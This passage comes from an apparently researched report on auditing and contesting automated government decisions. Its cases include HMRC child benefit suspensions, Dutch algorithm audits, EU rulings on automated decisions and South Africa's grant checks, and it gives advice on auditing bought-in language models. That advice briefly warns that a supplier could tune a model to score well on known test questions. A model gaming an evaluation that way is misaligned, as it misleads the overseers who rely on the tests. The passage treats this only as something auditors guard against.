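About 61% of the closed cases concerned people who were eligible. The same calculation in December would have given 93%, because eligible parents replied quickly and many of the others never replied. Recording errors also distorted the figures. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported a January total well above the final one, and HMRC corrected its figures in March.

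Even the final figures could be too high or too low. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably allowed some ineligible claimants to keep the benefit. It also treated people who didn't reply as ineligible, though some may have missed the letters. The number of claimants it classed as ineligible fell by about 300 between March and July as people successfully challenged the decision.

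The loss of the payroll check explains only part of the harm. When HMRC brought back a simpler version, it restored 5,327 payments, but the check didn't clear about 9,000 other eligible families. The pilot had already shown that suspensions would hit eligible families. HMRC suspended 3,656 claimants in the pilot and later confirmed 1,411 of them, nearly two in five, as eligible. It reported this as a 61% success rate in finding ineligible claims and treated the suspension of eligible families as an acceptable "small additional administrational burden".

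An internal audit in December 2025 found that the exercise had no single senior owner, so nobody had clear responsibility for stopping it. Staff at a workshop had decided to drop the payroll check without formally assessing the risks. HMRC apologised, backdated payments and offered compensation, but by April 2026 it had paid just £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It cited the low level of complaints and compensation as evidence about claimants' experience, but this is weak evidence because compensation largely depends on someone complaining.

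HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now checks payroll records first, uses ferry and rail data, and excludes Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, which is probably the most important change because a mistaken match no longer stops a family's income straight away. By late July HMRC had closed about 650 of the nearly 4,100 cases it had opened, and had found the claimant ineligible in almost half of them, compared with 39% in the first rollout. That share may change as it closes the rest.

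### Duties to report incidents

Few laws require a public body to report its software's mistakes to anyone outside. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report most personal data breaches, but a breach means a security failure, such as losing or leaking records, so a false fraud finding based on secure records doesn't count. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires agencies to monitor their systems for unintended results, but leaves most of the reporting to them.

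Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to a national regulator once it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. The provider has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A government agency that builds its own system counts as a provider, while one that buys a system must immediately inform the supplier and then the regulator of any serious incident. Because the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems, these duties won't apply to benefits decisions until December 2027.

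The article would probably not have covered a system like MiDAS, because the Act's definition of AI generally excludes programs that only apply rules written by people. It also depends on someone linking the harm to the system, a step that often fails. The report goes to a regulator, so the people affected may never hear of it.

In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents, which would make reports from different countries easier to compare but doesn't require anyone to file one. In September, California passed a law requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't apply to a welfare office with a faulty fraud program. In Britain, the board that oversees data sharing against fraud has introduced a yearly review in which public bodies must declare changes to their methods. HMRC hadn't told the board that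 it was dropping the payroll check, because it didn't think it had to. A yearly review would still have been too slow to catch a fault that affected nearly 24,000 families in three months.

A reporting duty designed for benefits systems would need a trigger that officials could apply before they knew what had caused the mistakes. For example, an agency might have to report whenever it reversed more than a set share of the decisions that relied on one data source.

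### Blame and silence

Officials who expect punishment for a mistake have a reason to hide it, so stricter reporting duties could produce fewer honest reports. Aviation offers the best-known answer to this problem. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which removes their names from the reports and has no power to discipline them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

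The aviation reporting scheme receives many thousands of reports a year, which suggests that people will disclose mistakes when it is safe to do so. The reports can't show how common those mistakes are, because people choose what to report. The scheme's contribution to safer flying is also hard to measure, since aircraft and training improved over the same decades. Pilots may also die if they ignore a hazard, which gives them a motive to report that officials who administer benefits don't have.

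Hospitals have also encouraged staff to report errors without fear of blame, with less success. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm done to patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Staff hadn't thought of most of the unreported harm as something to report, so removing blame wouldn't have led them to report it.

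In the child benefit case, junior staff dropped the payroll check openly and believed they had the authority to do so. Concealment doesn't seem to have been the main problem there either. A confidential hotline would have helped less than a manager whose job was to ask what would happen to eligible families.

A government can protect staff who report a fault without shielding the agency from liability. An airline owes compensation after a crash even if its pilots can report their mistakes in confidence. Michigan published the results of its review while Bauserman's lawsuit was still in progress, so the prospect of paying damages didn't prevent disclosure there, although the review began only after outside pressure.

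## What makes a system auditable

HMRC did not notice at first that the travel data behind its child benefit suspensions covered five years instead of one. People who run a system can easily miss such mistakes because they share the same assumptions about it, so an audit is done by someone who did not build or run the system. The auditor examines the system and its use against stated criteria. How much the auditor can find depends largely on what the agency decided, recorded and wrote into its contracts long before the audit began.

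### What the agency has to keep

An auditor needs a written purpose for the system and a pass mark that the agency set before testing it. If a benefits office decides in advance that its fraud model may flag at most 3% of honest claimants, and a test shows that it flags 5%, the model has failed. If the office had set no limit, it could decide after the test that 5% was acceptable. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that for 35% of the AI systems they were using, Dutch agencies didn't know whether the systems met expectations. The Court gives a lack of goals as one possible reason.

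The auditor also has to know which version of the system made a decision. The version includes the code, the trained model, the cut-off score and any reference data, such as benefit rates. If an office lowers its cut-off for investigations from 0.7 to 0.6 in March, it will investigate a claimant who scores 0.65 in April but not one who got the same score in February, even though the model is the same. An auditor who has only the April settings can't reproduce the February decision.

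For each case, a log should link the input data, the model version, the output, the official's final decision and any later reversal. If these records are in separate databases with no shared case number, an auditor can count the claims the model flagged and the claims officials refused, but can't tell whether they were the same claims. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022) adds the legal basis to the list of things to record. Many government systems produce results without recording the rules and data behind them, so staff have to reconstruct the case by hand if someone challenges a result.

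Good records can make an audit far more specific. Britain's National Audit Office could follow the child benefit suspensions week by week in 2026 because HMRC had dated counts of new enquiries and phone calls. But detailed logs hold a lot of sensitive information, so an agency has to restrict who can read them, though it shouldn't delete them while people can still challenge the decisions.

Logs record what the agency decided, but not whether the decision was right. To judge that, the auditor needs outcome data, including results from a random comparison group. This group is hard to create afterwards. Officials can reopen a random sample of two-year-old claims, but by then some claimants will have moved or thrown away their payslips.

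If the agency bought the system, the supplier may hold much of this evidence. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. A court found that the contractor had given no information about the algorithm's factors, and that this created an unacceptable risk of wrongly depriving people of support.

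An agency has the most power over a supplier before it signs the contract. To keep the system auditable, it can require the supplier to disclose which inputs the system uses, hand over logs, allow independent tests and announce changes before they take effect. The supplier should also keep old versions of the system long enough to rerun disputed cases. If the supplier has real trade secrets, auditors can agree to keep them confidential.

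### What different levels of access can show

Suppose a fraud model treats a blank "previous address" field as a sign that someone moves often. People who have just arrived in the country often leave the field blank, so they get high fraud scores even though nobody intended that.

An auditor who sees only documents can learn what the system is for, who approved it and which tests the agency reports having run. The auditor might notice that the last test was in March but the current version dates from June, or that nobody compared results for recent arrivals. The auditor could then conclude that the agency has no evidence that the system treats people fairly, but not that it treats them unfairly.

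Documents can still reveal a serious fault. Dutch inspectors found that a system for estimating the risk of reoffending relied on old data about prisoners in Sweden (DutchNews.nl, 2026). It usually underestimated the risk, particularly for drug users and people with serious psychological problems. The probation service has stopped using it. A note on where the data came from would have been enough to make an auditor ask whether the data suited Dutch offenders.

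An auditor who can also submit test cases could enter 500 pairs of invented claims, identical except that one claim in each pair has a blank address. If the score jumps in 400 of the pairs, the blank caused it. But the auditor must already suspect the address field, because even a form with 40 yes-or-no questions has about a trillion possible combinations of answers, too many to test. Invented claims also don't show how many real people the fault affects. The test copy may differ from the live system too, which the auditor can check only by rerunning logged cases.

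An auditor with full access to the model, data and logs can rerun last year's claims, count the people with blank addresses and see whose results change when the blanks are filled. Comparing error rates between groups may also reveal faults that nobody suspected. But access can't supply outcomes the agency never established, and it may not produce a simple explanation of a complex model's score.

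### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) had few guidelines to follow when it began to examine algorithms, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*. It therefore developed its own criteria for *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The following year it applied them to nine systems, and the full results are in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022).

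The Court chose systems that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed most likely to have problems. The results therefore can't show what share of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

The criteria are dozens of questions about governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management. Ethical principles apply to all four areas. For example, has the agency defined the system's purpose? Has it recorded its agreements with outside suppliers? Does it monitor the output? Does it remove access rights when an employee leaves?

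At least two auditors used documents and interviews to rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. The agencies could respond and send more evidence before the Court settled its assessment. An ineffective safeguard left a high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. A system failed if a high risk remained on any of the important points.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main weaknesses |
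|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing agency | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed | – |
| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Passed | – |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends councils signals for checking welfare payments | Passed | – |
| Enterprise Agency | Assesses risk in claims for Covid business support | Failed | Access controls |
| Benefits department | Helps decide rent benefit claims | Failed | Access controls |
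| Social Insurance Bank | Helps decide state pension claims | Failed | Access controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed | No bias checks or privacy assessment, access controls |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Agreements with supplier, access controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Helps assess passport photos | Failed | Agreements with supplier, no privacy assessment, access controls |

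None of the six organisations that failed could show that only authorised staff could open or change the system. Someone who can alter a pension program unnoticed can change who gets a pension. Weak access control also undermines the rest of the audit, because the auditor can't be sure which version of the system made a decision.

The passport photo system had become a black box even to the office that used it. The office had outsourced the system's development and management under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. It didn't know which variables the software used, so it couldn't check whether the software still worked as intended or whether it rejected people of some nationalities more often. The Court didn't establish that rejection rates differed by nationality.

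Some agencies took the absence of error messages as proof that their software was working. But a program can lose 200 of 10,000 applications without producing an error message, and staff would discover the loss only by comparing the number that went in with the number that came out. The Enterprise Agency used past experience to improve its risk model, but hadn't analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. It therefore couldn't show whether it was approving and refusing the right claims.

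All three systems that passed were technically simple, but the other four simple systems failed, as did both complex ones. The Court saw the models and could broadly explain how most of them worked. But it assessed safeguards and describes no tests of its own to measure how often the algorithms were wrong, so a pass is limited evidence of accuracy. The fines agency passed because it had good agreements on data quality and regularly monitored performance. These safeguards are a reason to expect that most fines reach the right person, but they don't show how many do.

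### The 2024 review and later findings

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 organisations to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had abandoned. It didn't check their answers. The organisations reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended.

Only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were in the national algorithm register. That share is a little unfair to the agencies because the 433 include abandoned systems and experiments, and agencies didn't have to register everything. But even if all 22 were in use, they would make up 18% of the systems in use.

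Agencies had assessed the risks of 132 (46%) of the 287 systems they were using or testing. They had not assessed 81 and didn't know whether an assessment existed for the other 74. An assessment that nobody can find is of little use to an auditor. Some agencies said their experiments were too new to assess, which is reasonable if they assess the systems before real cases depend on them. Assessments were also missing for about a third of the systems that agencies themselves classed as high-risk, which is harder to excuse.

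Ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of Parliament, in a written answer that the EU's AI Act would soon make risk assessments compulsory for high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed those rules. The national register had grown to 675 entries by January 2025, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025). That total can't be compared with the 22 because the register also covers local authorities and algorithms that aren't AI.

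In May 2025 the Court criticised an algorithm that the benefits department uses to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The department offers these parents a personal adviser, and more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. The Court was concerned that colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. An auditor could have tested the model extensively without finding this problem, because it arose from how the department handled the information afterwards. The algorithm was still in use and unregistered in December 2026, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

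### Bought-in language models

Dutch government agencies had bought 29% of the AI systems they were using or testing when the Netherlands Court of Audit reviewed them in 2024. One agency told the Court that it might acquire AI without knowing it, because ordinary software increasingly includes some. Ministries have also been careless with public cloud services. The Court's *Dark clouds are looming* (2025) reports that they hadn't assessed the risks of 84 of the 126 most important ones they used.

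If the supplier updates a language model often, the version an auditor tested may be replaced before the audit report comes out. To detect changes, an agency can keep a fixed set of test questions and have experts grade the answers. It should repeat the test after every announced update, and at regular intervals in case the supplier doesn't announce one. The supplier shouldn't see the questions, since it could adjust the model to do well on them.

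A test that compares two versions of a system needs many questions. Suppose the new version gets 20 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 10 right that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The auditor also has to repeat each question, because the same model can answer it differently each time. If a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question 5% of the time, an auditor who asks it once has a 95% chance of missing the problem. Asking 20 times still leaves a 36% chance, and getting below 5% takes 59 attempts. Some suppliers let customers reduce the randomness, which makes answers more consistent but not necessarily more correct.

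An auditor can draw 500 logged requests at random and have experts compare the answers with the original files, since nobody can test everything that staff might ask. This gives an estimate of the error rate for the work staff did in that period. The estimate stops applying if staff start assessing claims with a tool meant for drafting letters. The log has to include the hidden instructions and any documents the model received, because a wrong answer may come from those instead of the model.

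Random samples can easily miss rare but serious failures, so auditors should also try to provoke them. If they succeed, they know the failure is possible but not how common it is, because they deliberately chose difficult requests. Both kinds of test are more informative when the agency restricts what the model is used for. A tool that only summarises asylum interviews is easier to audit than a general assistant, because the auditor knows what kind of input to expect and what a good summary should contain.

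### How much reassurance an audit justifies

An audit applies to the system as it was when the auditor examined it. The usual remedy is continuous monitoring, which the Court also recommends, but it can be slow to detect a change. Suppose officials recheck 50 random decisions a month and the error rate rises from 2% to 6%. They should then find about three errors a month instead of one. But even if the rate had stayed at 2%, they would find three or more in about one month in 13, so a single month with three errors is weak evidence of a change. Over six months, they would expect 18 errors instead of 6, which would leave almost no doubt that the rate had risen.

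Six months is too long to wait when a fault affects many people at once, as it did in HMRC's child benefit suspensions. So an agency also needs to watch for sudden increases in phone calls and reversed decisions, even though these are poor measures of the error rate. Since agencies usually monitor themselves, an outside auditor should occasionally recheck some of the same cases.

Another objection is that agencies can choose criteria they know they will pass. Under the AI Act, they often classify their own systems, and a lower risk class brings fewer duties. The Court pointed out this incentive in 2024, though it didn't show that any agency had acted on it. Three organisations placed their fingerprint-matching systems in three different risk classes. The systems may have been used for different purposes, but an outside auditor should at least ask whether that explains the difference.

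External criteria can also be disputed. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the responsible minister objected that the Court had judged the police's forecasting system under general data protection law, although a separate law covers police data. The police had concluded that this law didn't require a privacy assessment. If the police were right, the minister's objection to one of the findings is fair, but it doesn't address the criticism that they hadn't checked for bias.

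The minister told the Tweede Kamer that the system's design limited how far it could reinforce any prejudice in police work. The system forecast both burglary and drug dealing, and this claim is easier to accept for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug dealing, which police mostly find where they look for it. Regular tests of the forecasts would have been better evidence than an argument about the design. The police have since stopped using the system, and NL Times (2023) reported that they had also withdrawn, rather than re-evaluated, a tool for predicting who would become violent.

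Auditors are also in short supply. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), from the Dutch data protection authority, warns that councillors, local auditors and ombudsmen have limited capacity and expertise to oversee AI. Yet local authorities use most of the AI systems in the Dutch public sector. If overstretched auditors check only whether the paperwork exists, agencies will learn to satisfy them with paperwork alone.

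People can also assume an audit covered more than it did. One government letter to the Tweede Kamer mentions the Court's audit of the rules for rent benefit, then says the system pays out €15.8 billion a year to 5.7 million households. That total covers four benefits, but the Court had audited the rules for only one. A hurried reader could easily think auditors had checked the whole system.

A certificate marked only "audited" or "passed" can lead to this mistake. A published report can prevent it by giving the version, the date, the tests the auditor ran and the groups or uses nobody tested. It should also set a date or event, such as a new version, after which the agency can no longer rely on the result. Publication also makes it harder for an agency to ignore the findings. The Court had published its criticism of the childcare benefit algorithm, so journalists could check 19 months later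 whether the department had registered the algorithm.

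## Reasons, human review and appeal in a single case

An audit might find that 95% of the claims a fraud model flags are fraudulent. That figure is little help to a claimant who has just lost their income, because it is the same for everyone the model flagged. They need to know what information about their own claim led to the decision, and how to show that the information is wrong.

### Why an average isn't a reason

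Suppose a model flags 100 claims, of which 95 are fraudulent, and the agency stops all 100 payments because of the flags. The agency gives the five honest claimants the same justification as the other 95. None of the five can answer it, because saying "I am honest" doesn't contradict a 95% fraud rate, which already allows for five honest people.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar puzzle in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. With no other evidence, the chance that any particular spectator sneaked in is 50.1%. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not, so the organisers could apparently win a case against every spectator, including the 499 who paid. Most people think that result is wrong, and many would still think so if only 50 had paid.

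One objection is that all evidence is uncertain. Eyewitnesses are often less reliable than 95%, yet courts convict people on their word. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed answering this objection by asking whether the evidence would have been different if the facts had been different. A payslip from an undeclared job probably wouldn't exist if the claimant had no such job, but a spectator would be sitting in the same stadium whether or not they had paid.

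A fraud score that depends only on age and postcode fails that test, because it would be the same whether or not the claimant was honest. A score that rose because an employer reported undeclared wages does better, because it depends partly on what the claimant did. But then the agency can cite the wage report itself, and the claimant can reply that the employer mixed up two people. The score may have been a good reason to open the file, but the agency doesn't need it to justify the decision.

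A finding of fraud also requires intent, which a mismatch between two records can't establish, as Michigan's reversed findings showed.

Even a truthful explanation of the software's output may not be a good reason for the decision. If a model flagged someone because they had moved house three times, the agency can tell them so and they will understand the flag, but moving house isn't a legal ground for refusing a benefit.

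### Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have serious effects on a person. It allows them only in limited circumstances, such as when a law authorises them and provides safeguards.

The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks use the scores to decide whom to lend to. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duties under Article 22, and the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", according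 to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

The same regulation covers public authorities, so an agency whose officials refuse nearly everyone with a bad score can't safely assume that an official's signature takes the decision outside Article 22. The agency needs to know how often its officials depart from the score, but many agencies don't keep count.

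The second ruling concerned a mobile phone company in Austria that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the judgment as requiring the company that made the assessment to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

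An agency might explain a refusal by writing, "If your recorded income had been €80 lower, we would have approved your claim." The claimant can then check the income figure. But the explanation shows only how the software reached its result, not whether the recorded income was right. For a complex model, there may be dozens of such explanations, and an agency could pick the one that reveals least. It should choose one about a fact the claimant can check or dispute.

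The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. National law can't give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure. An agency that bought its system therefore can't refuse to explain it simply by saying that the method belongs to the supplier.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft by member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

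### Newer rules in Europe, Britain and Canada

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most kinds of high-risk system and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so an agency can't avoid it by having an official make the final choice. However, it generally won't cover decisions by fixed-rule programs, and people refused benefits will probably have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

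Britain has moved in the other direction with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions but keeps a stricter rule for those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. These safeguards apply only when a decision had no "meaningful human involvement". HMRC's child benefit suspensions would be hard to classify, because staff entered each one by hand but before hearing from the parent.

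Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to give notice that they are automating a decision, explain the result and tell people how to challenge it. At the two highest of the four impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with very little money. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) takes applications online and checks them automatically against government databases and bank records. Applicants who receive more than R624 in their bank account in a month don't get the grant.

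In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa found both kinds of check unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People stayed on the tax, student aid and unemployment insurance lists after they should have come off, and SASSA refused them without finding out why they were listed. The government thought applicants should keep their own entries up to date. The judge called this absurd because the databases belong to the government.

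The bank check had a different fault. It could add up deposits correctly, but it treated them all as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, points out that a deposit might be a temporary loan or money received for someone else. Some applicants also share an account with relatives. The judge held that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments. Better software for reading bank statements wouldn't have solved the problem, because SASSA was measuring deposits instead of income.

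The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available, and said that applicants could appeal if it wrongly excluded them. But the rules barred them from submitting new evidence on appeal. An applicant who was refused because a brother's wages had passed through their account couldn't send a letter from the brother. The government conceded that this procedure was too narrow. The judge struck out the ban on new evidence and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices.

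The judge agreed that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, and allowed SASSA to keep asking applicants how much money they had received. The ruling therefore isn't a general ban on automated checks. It also rests partly on a finding that the government kept the checks to reduce the number of people it had to pay. An agency that relied on equally poor data in good faith could try to argue that its case is different, though the judge also found the checks unreasonable in themselves.

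Nobody has reliably measured how many people SASSA wrongly refused. The organisations that brought the case cited an estimate of 35%, which researchers had inferred from the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people change jobs. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that when the case went to appeal, the same organisations put the database error rate at 33% and said that 99% of appeals to SASSA failed. The 99% figure is not evidence that SASSA's original decisions were right, because people who can't submit new evidence will usually lose.

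Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new regulations came in. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the checks can't account for the whole fall. The government later raised the limit to R624.

The High Court's ruling may be overturned. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November. Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa* that the Treasury told the judges expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and that the judges questioned whether online applications shut out people without phones.

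### Whether officials catch the mistakes

Lawmakers often require an official to review what the software produces. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that officials may "rubber stamp" the result because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. They may also follow the software to limit their own responsibility if something goes wrong.

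Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, developed this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which, on the evidence, people are bad at. Such policies can even do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid blame. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then have a say in whether the agency could use the algorithm.

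Several recent experiments support Green's view of what people can do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from software. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured candidates of one race, people also favoured those candidates, up to 90% of the time.

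In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check suggested labels, some of which were wrong. Participants who had to correct the errors they reported accepted more wrong suggestions, apparently because reporting an error made more work for them. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it.

None of these experiments tested officials deciding benefit claims. The participants also had few ways to tell that the software was wrong, whereas an official may have a long case file and be able to phone the claimant.

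Evidence from public employees is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screen calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the county's risk tool to display some incorrect scores. Staff, who also had the caller's account and other records, were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In an experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that participants followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert.

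These results are consistent with each other if the value of a review depends on what the reviewer knows. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reached a similar conclusion in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, and to be less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better.

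Review is most likely to help when the official has information that the software lacks, such as the claimant's explanation of a bank deposit. An official who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for disagreeing with the software. Review probably also works better if officials form their own view before they see the software's recommendation, or never see it, as with DWP's advances model.

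The official also needs enough time to review the case, and disagreeing must take no more work than agreeing. If approving a refusal takes one click and overturning it takes a two-page memo, tired staff will approve refusals. Officials should also learn which of their decisions were wrong, since otherwise they can't tell whether their judgment is reliable.

Agencies often cite how frequently their officials overrule the software, but that number can mislead. Suppose software recommends 1,000 refusals in each of two offices, 100 of them wrong, and officials in each office overturn 50, or 5%. In the first office, 45 of those 50 refusals were wrong, so 55 people still lose money they were entitled to. In the second, only 10 were wrong, so 90 people lose out, and the office also pays 40 people who weren't entitled. To compare the offices, an agency could add files with known errors to the normal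 workload and count how many its officials catch, making sure no real claimant's payment depends on the test.

The claimant can supply information too, provided the agency asks before it acts, as HMRC now does with child benefit. If the claimant appeals, someone who didn't make the first decision should hear the case and accept new evidence.

### Guessing at a visa decision

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. The software places applications in tiers by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of some simple ones, although an officer still makes the final decision. The software never refuses an application. Officers don't see its analysis or know its rules, which should stop them from deferring to it.

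The system's design is careful, at least as documented. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published impact assessment and an outside technical review with what applicants wrote online. The department uses a decision tree, a model that people can read as a series of yes-or-no questions. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The assessment put the system at the second-lowest impact level, which requires peer review, basic testing for bias and a way for people to challenge decisions. It described the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact".

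The researchers then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic, and three groups, with about 160 posts (5%) in total, dealt specifically with visitor visas. This sample is small and comes from people who chose to discuss their cases online, so it can't show how common any experience is.

In one post, someone described a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stop. An officer refused the visa because the friend's "assets and financial situation are insufficient" for the purpose of the trip. The refusal letter didn't state how much would have been sufficient, or whether the officer had considered how short the stop was. Other users tried to fill such gaps from their own experience, advising applicants to prove they owned property or to include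 a letter from their employer granting leave.

Applicants also tried to work out how long they would wait. Participants in one discussion said the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, though one reported getting an answer after 270. Some wondered whether having a US visa would speed up their applications. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for a birth in November, so a late approval could be as bad as a refusal for her, yet the assessment gave little weight to waiting.

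Das and colleagues conclude that the department made the system understandable to auditors but not to applicants. Applicants also faced different uncertainties depending on their nationality and where they applied, and waiting burdened them in ways the assessment missed. The researchers warn that if people guess at hidden criteria, some may misrepresent their circumstances, giving officers more to check and making others wait longer.

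Officers, not the software, make all refusals, so the department could make its vague refusal letters clearer without changing the model. The software matters more for delays, because it helps decide which applications take the quicker route. To keep their view independent, officers can't see how the system sorted an application, so they can't tell the applicant why it took so long. The department could keep this safeguard and have someone else explain the delay.

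### One decision in two letters

Suppose an agency stops someone's housing support after software classifies a payment into their bank account as wages. It could send this invented letter, which hides the uncertainty:

> Following advanced checks, we have established that your income is above the limit for housing support. Your payments will stop on 1 May. A trained officer made this decision. If you disagree, you may ask us to reconsider.

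Every sentence could be defended if the payment really was wages. But the claimant doesn't know which payment caused the problem, so they can't explain it, and nothing tells them that software classified it. A better letter would give the reason first and keep the general error rate separate, because the error rate isn't the reason:

> We have decided to stop your housing support on 1 May because your income in March was above the limit of £1,200. We counted £1,310, including a payment of £412 on 3 March that we believe was wages. Without that payment, your income would have been £898 and your support would continue. A computer program classified the payment as wages, and an official then read your bank statement and claim form and agreed. We wrote to you on 2 April to ask about the payment but have not had a reply. The program sometimes classifies loans, gifts or money held for someone else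 as wages. In January we checked 500 randomly chosen payments that it had classified as wages and found that 40 were not, which suggests an error rate of 6% to 11% for such payments. We have not tested whether it makes more mistakes with shared accounts. If the payment was not wages, or anything else here is wrong, you have until 30 April to tell us by phone, by post or at any of our offices. You can send new evidence, such as a note from the person who paid you. An official who was not involved in this decision will look at your case, and we will keep paying you until they have decided. If you still disagree, you can appeal to an independent tribunal, and we will send you the form.

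## Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

An official might hesitate to send the better of the two housing support letters, fearing that people will trust the agency less once it admits how often its program is wrong and what it hasn't tested.

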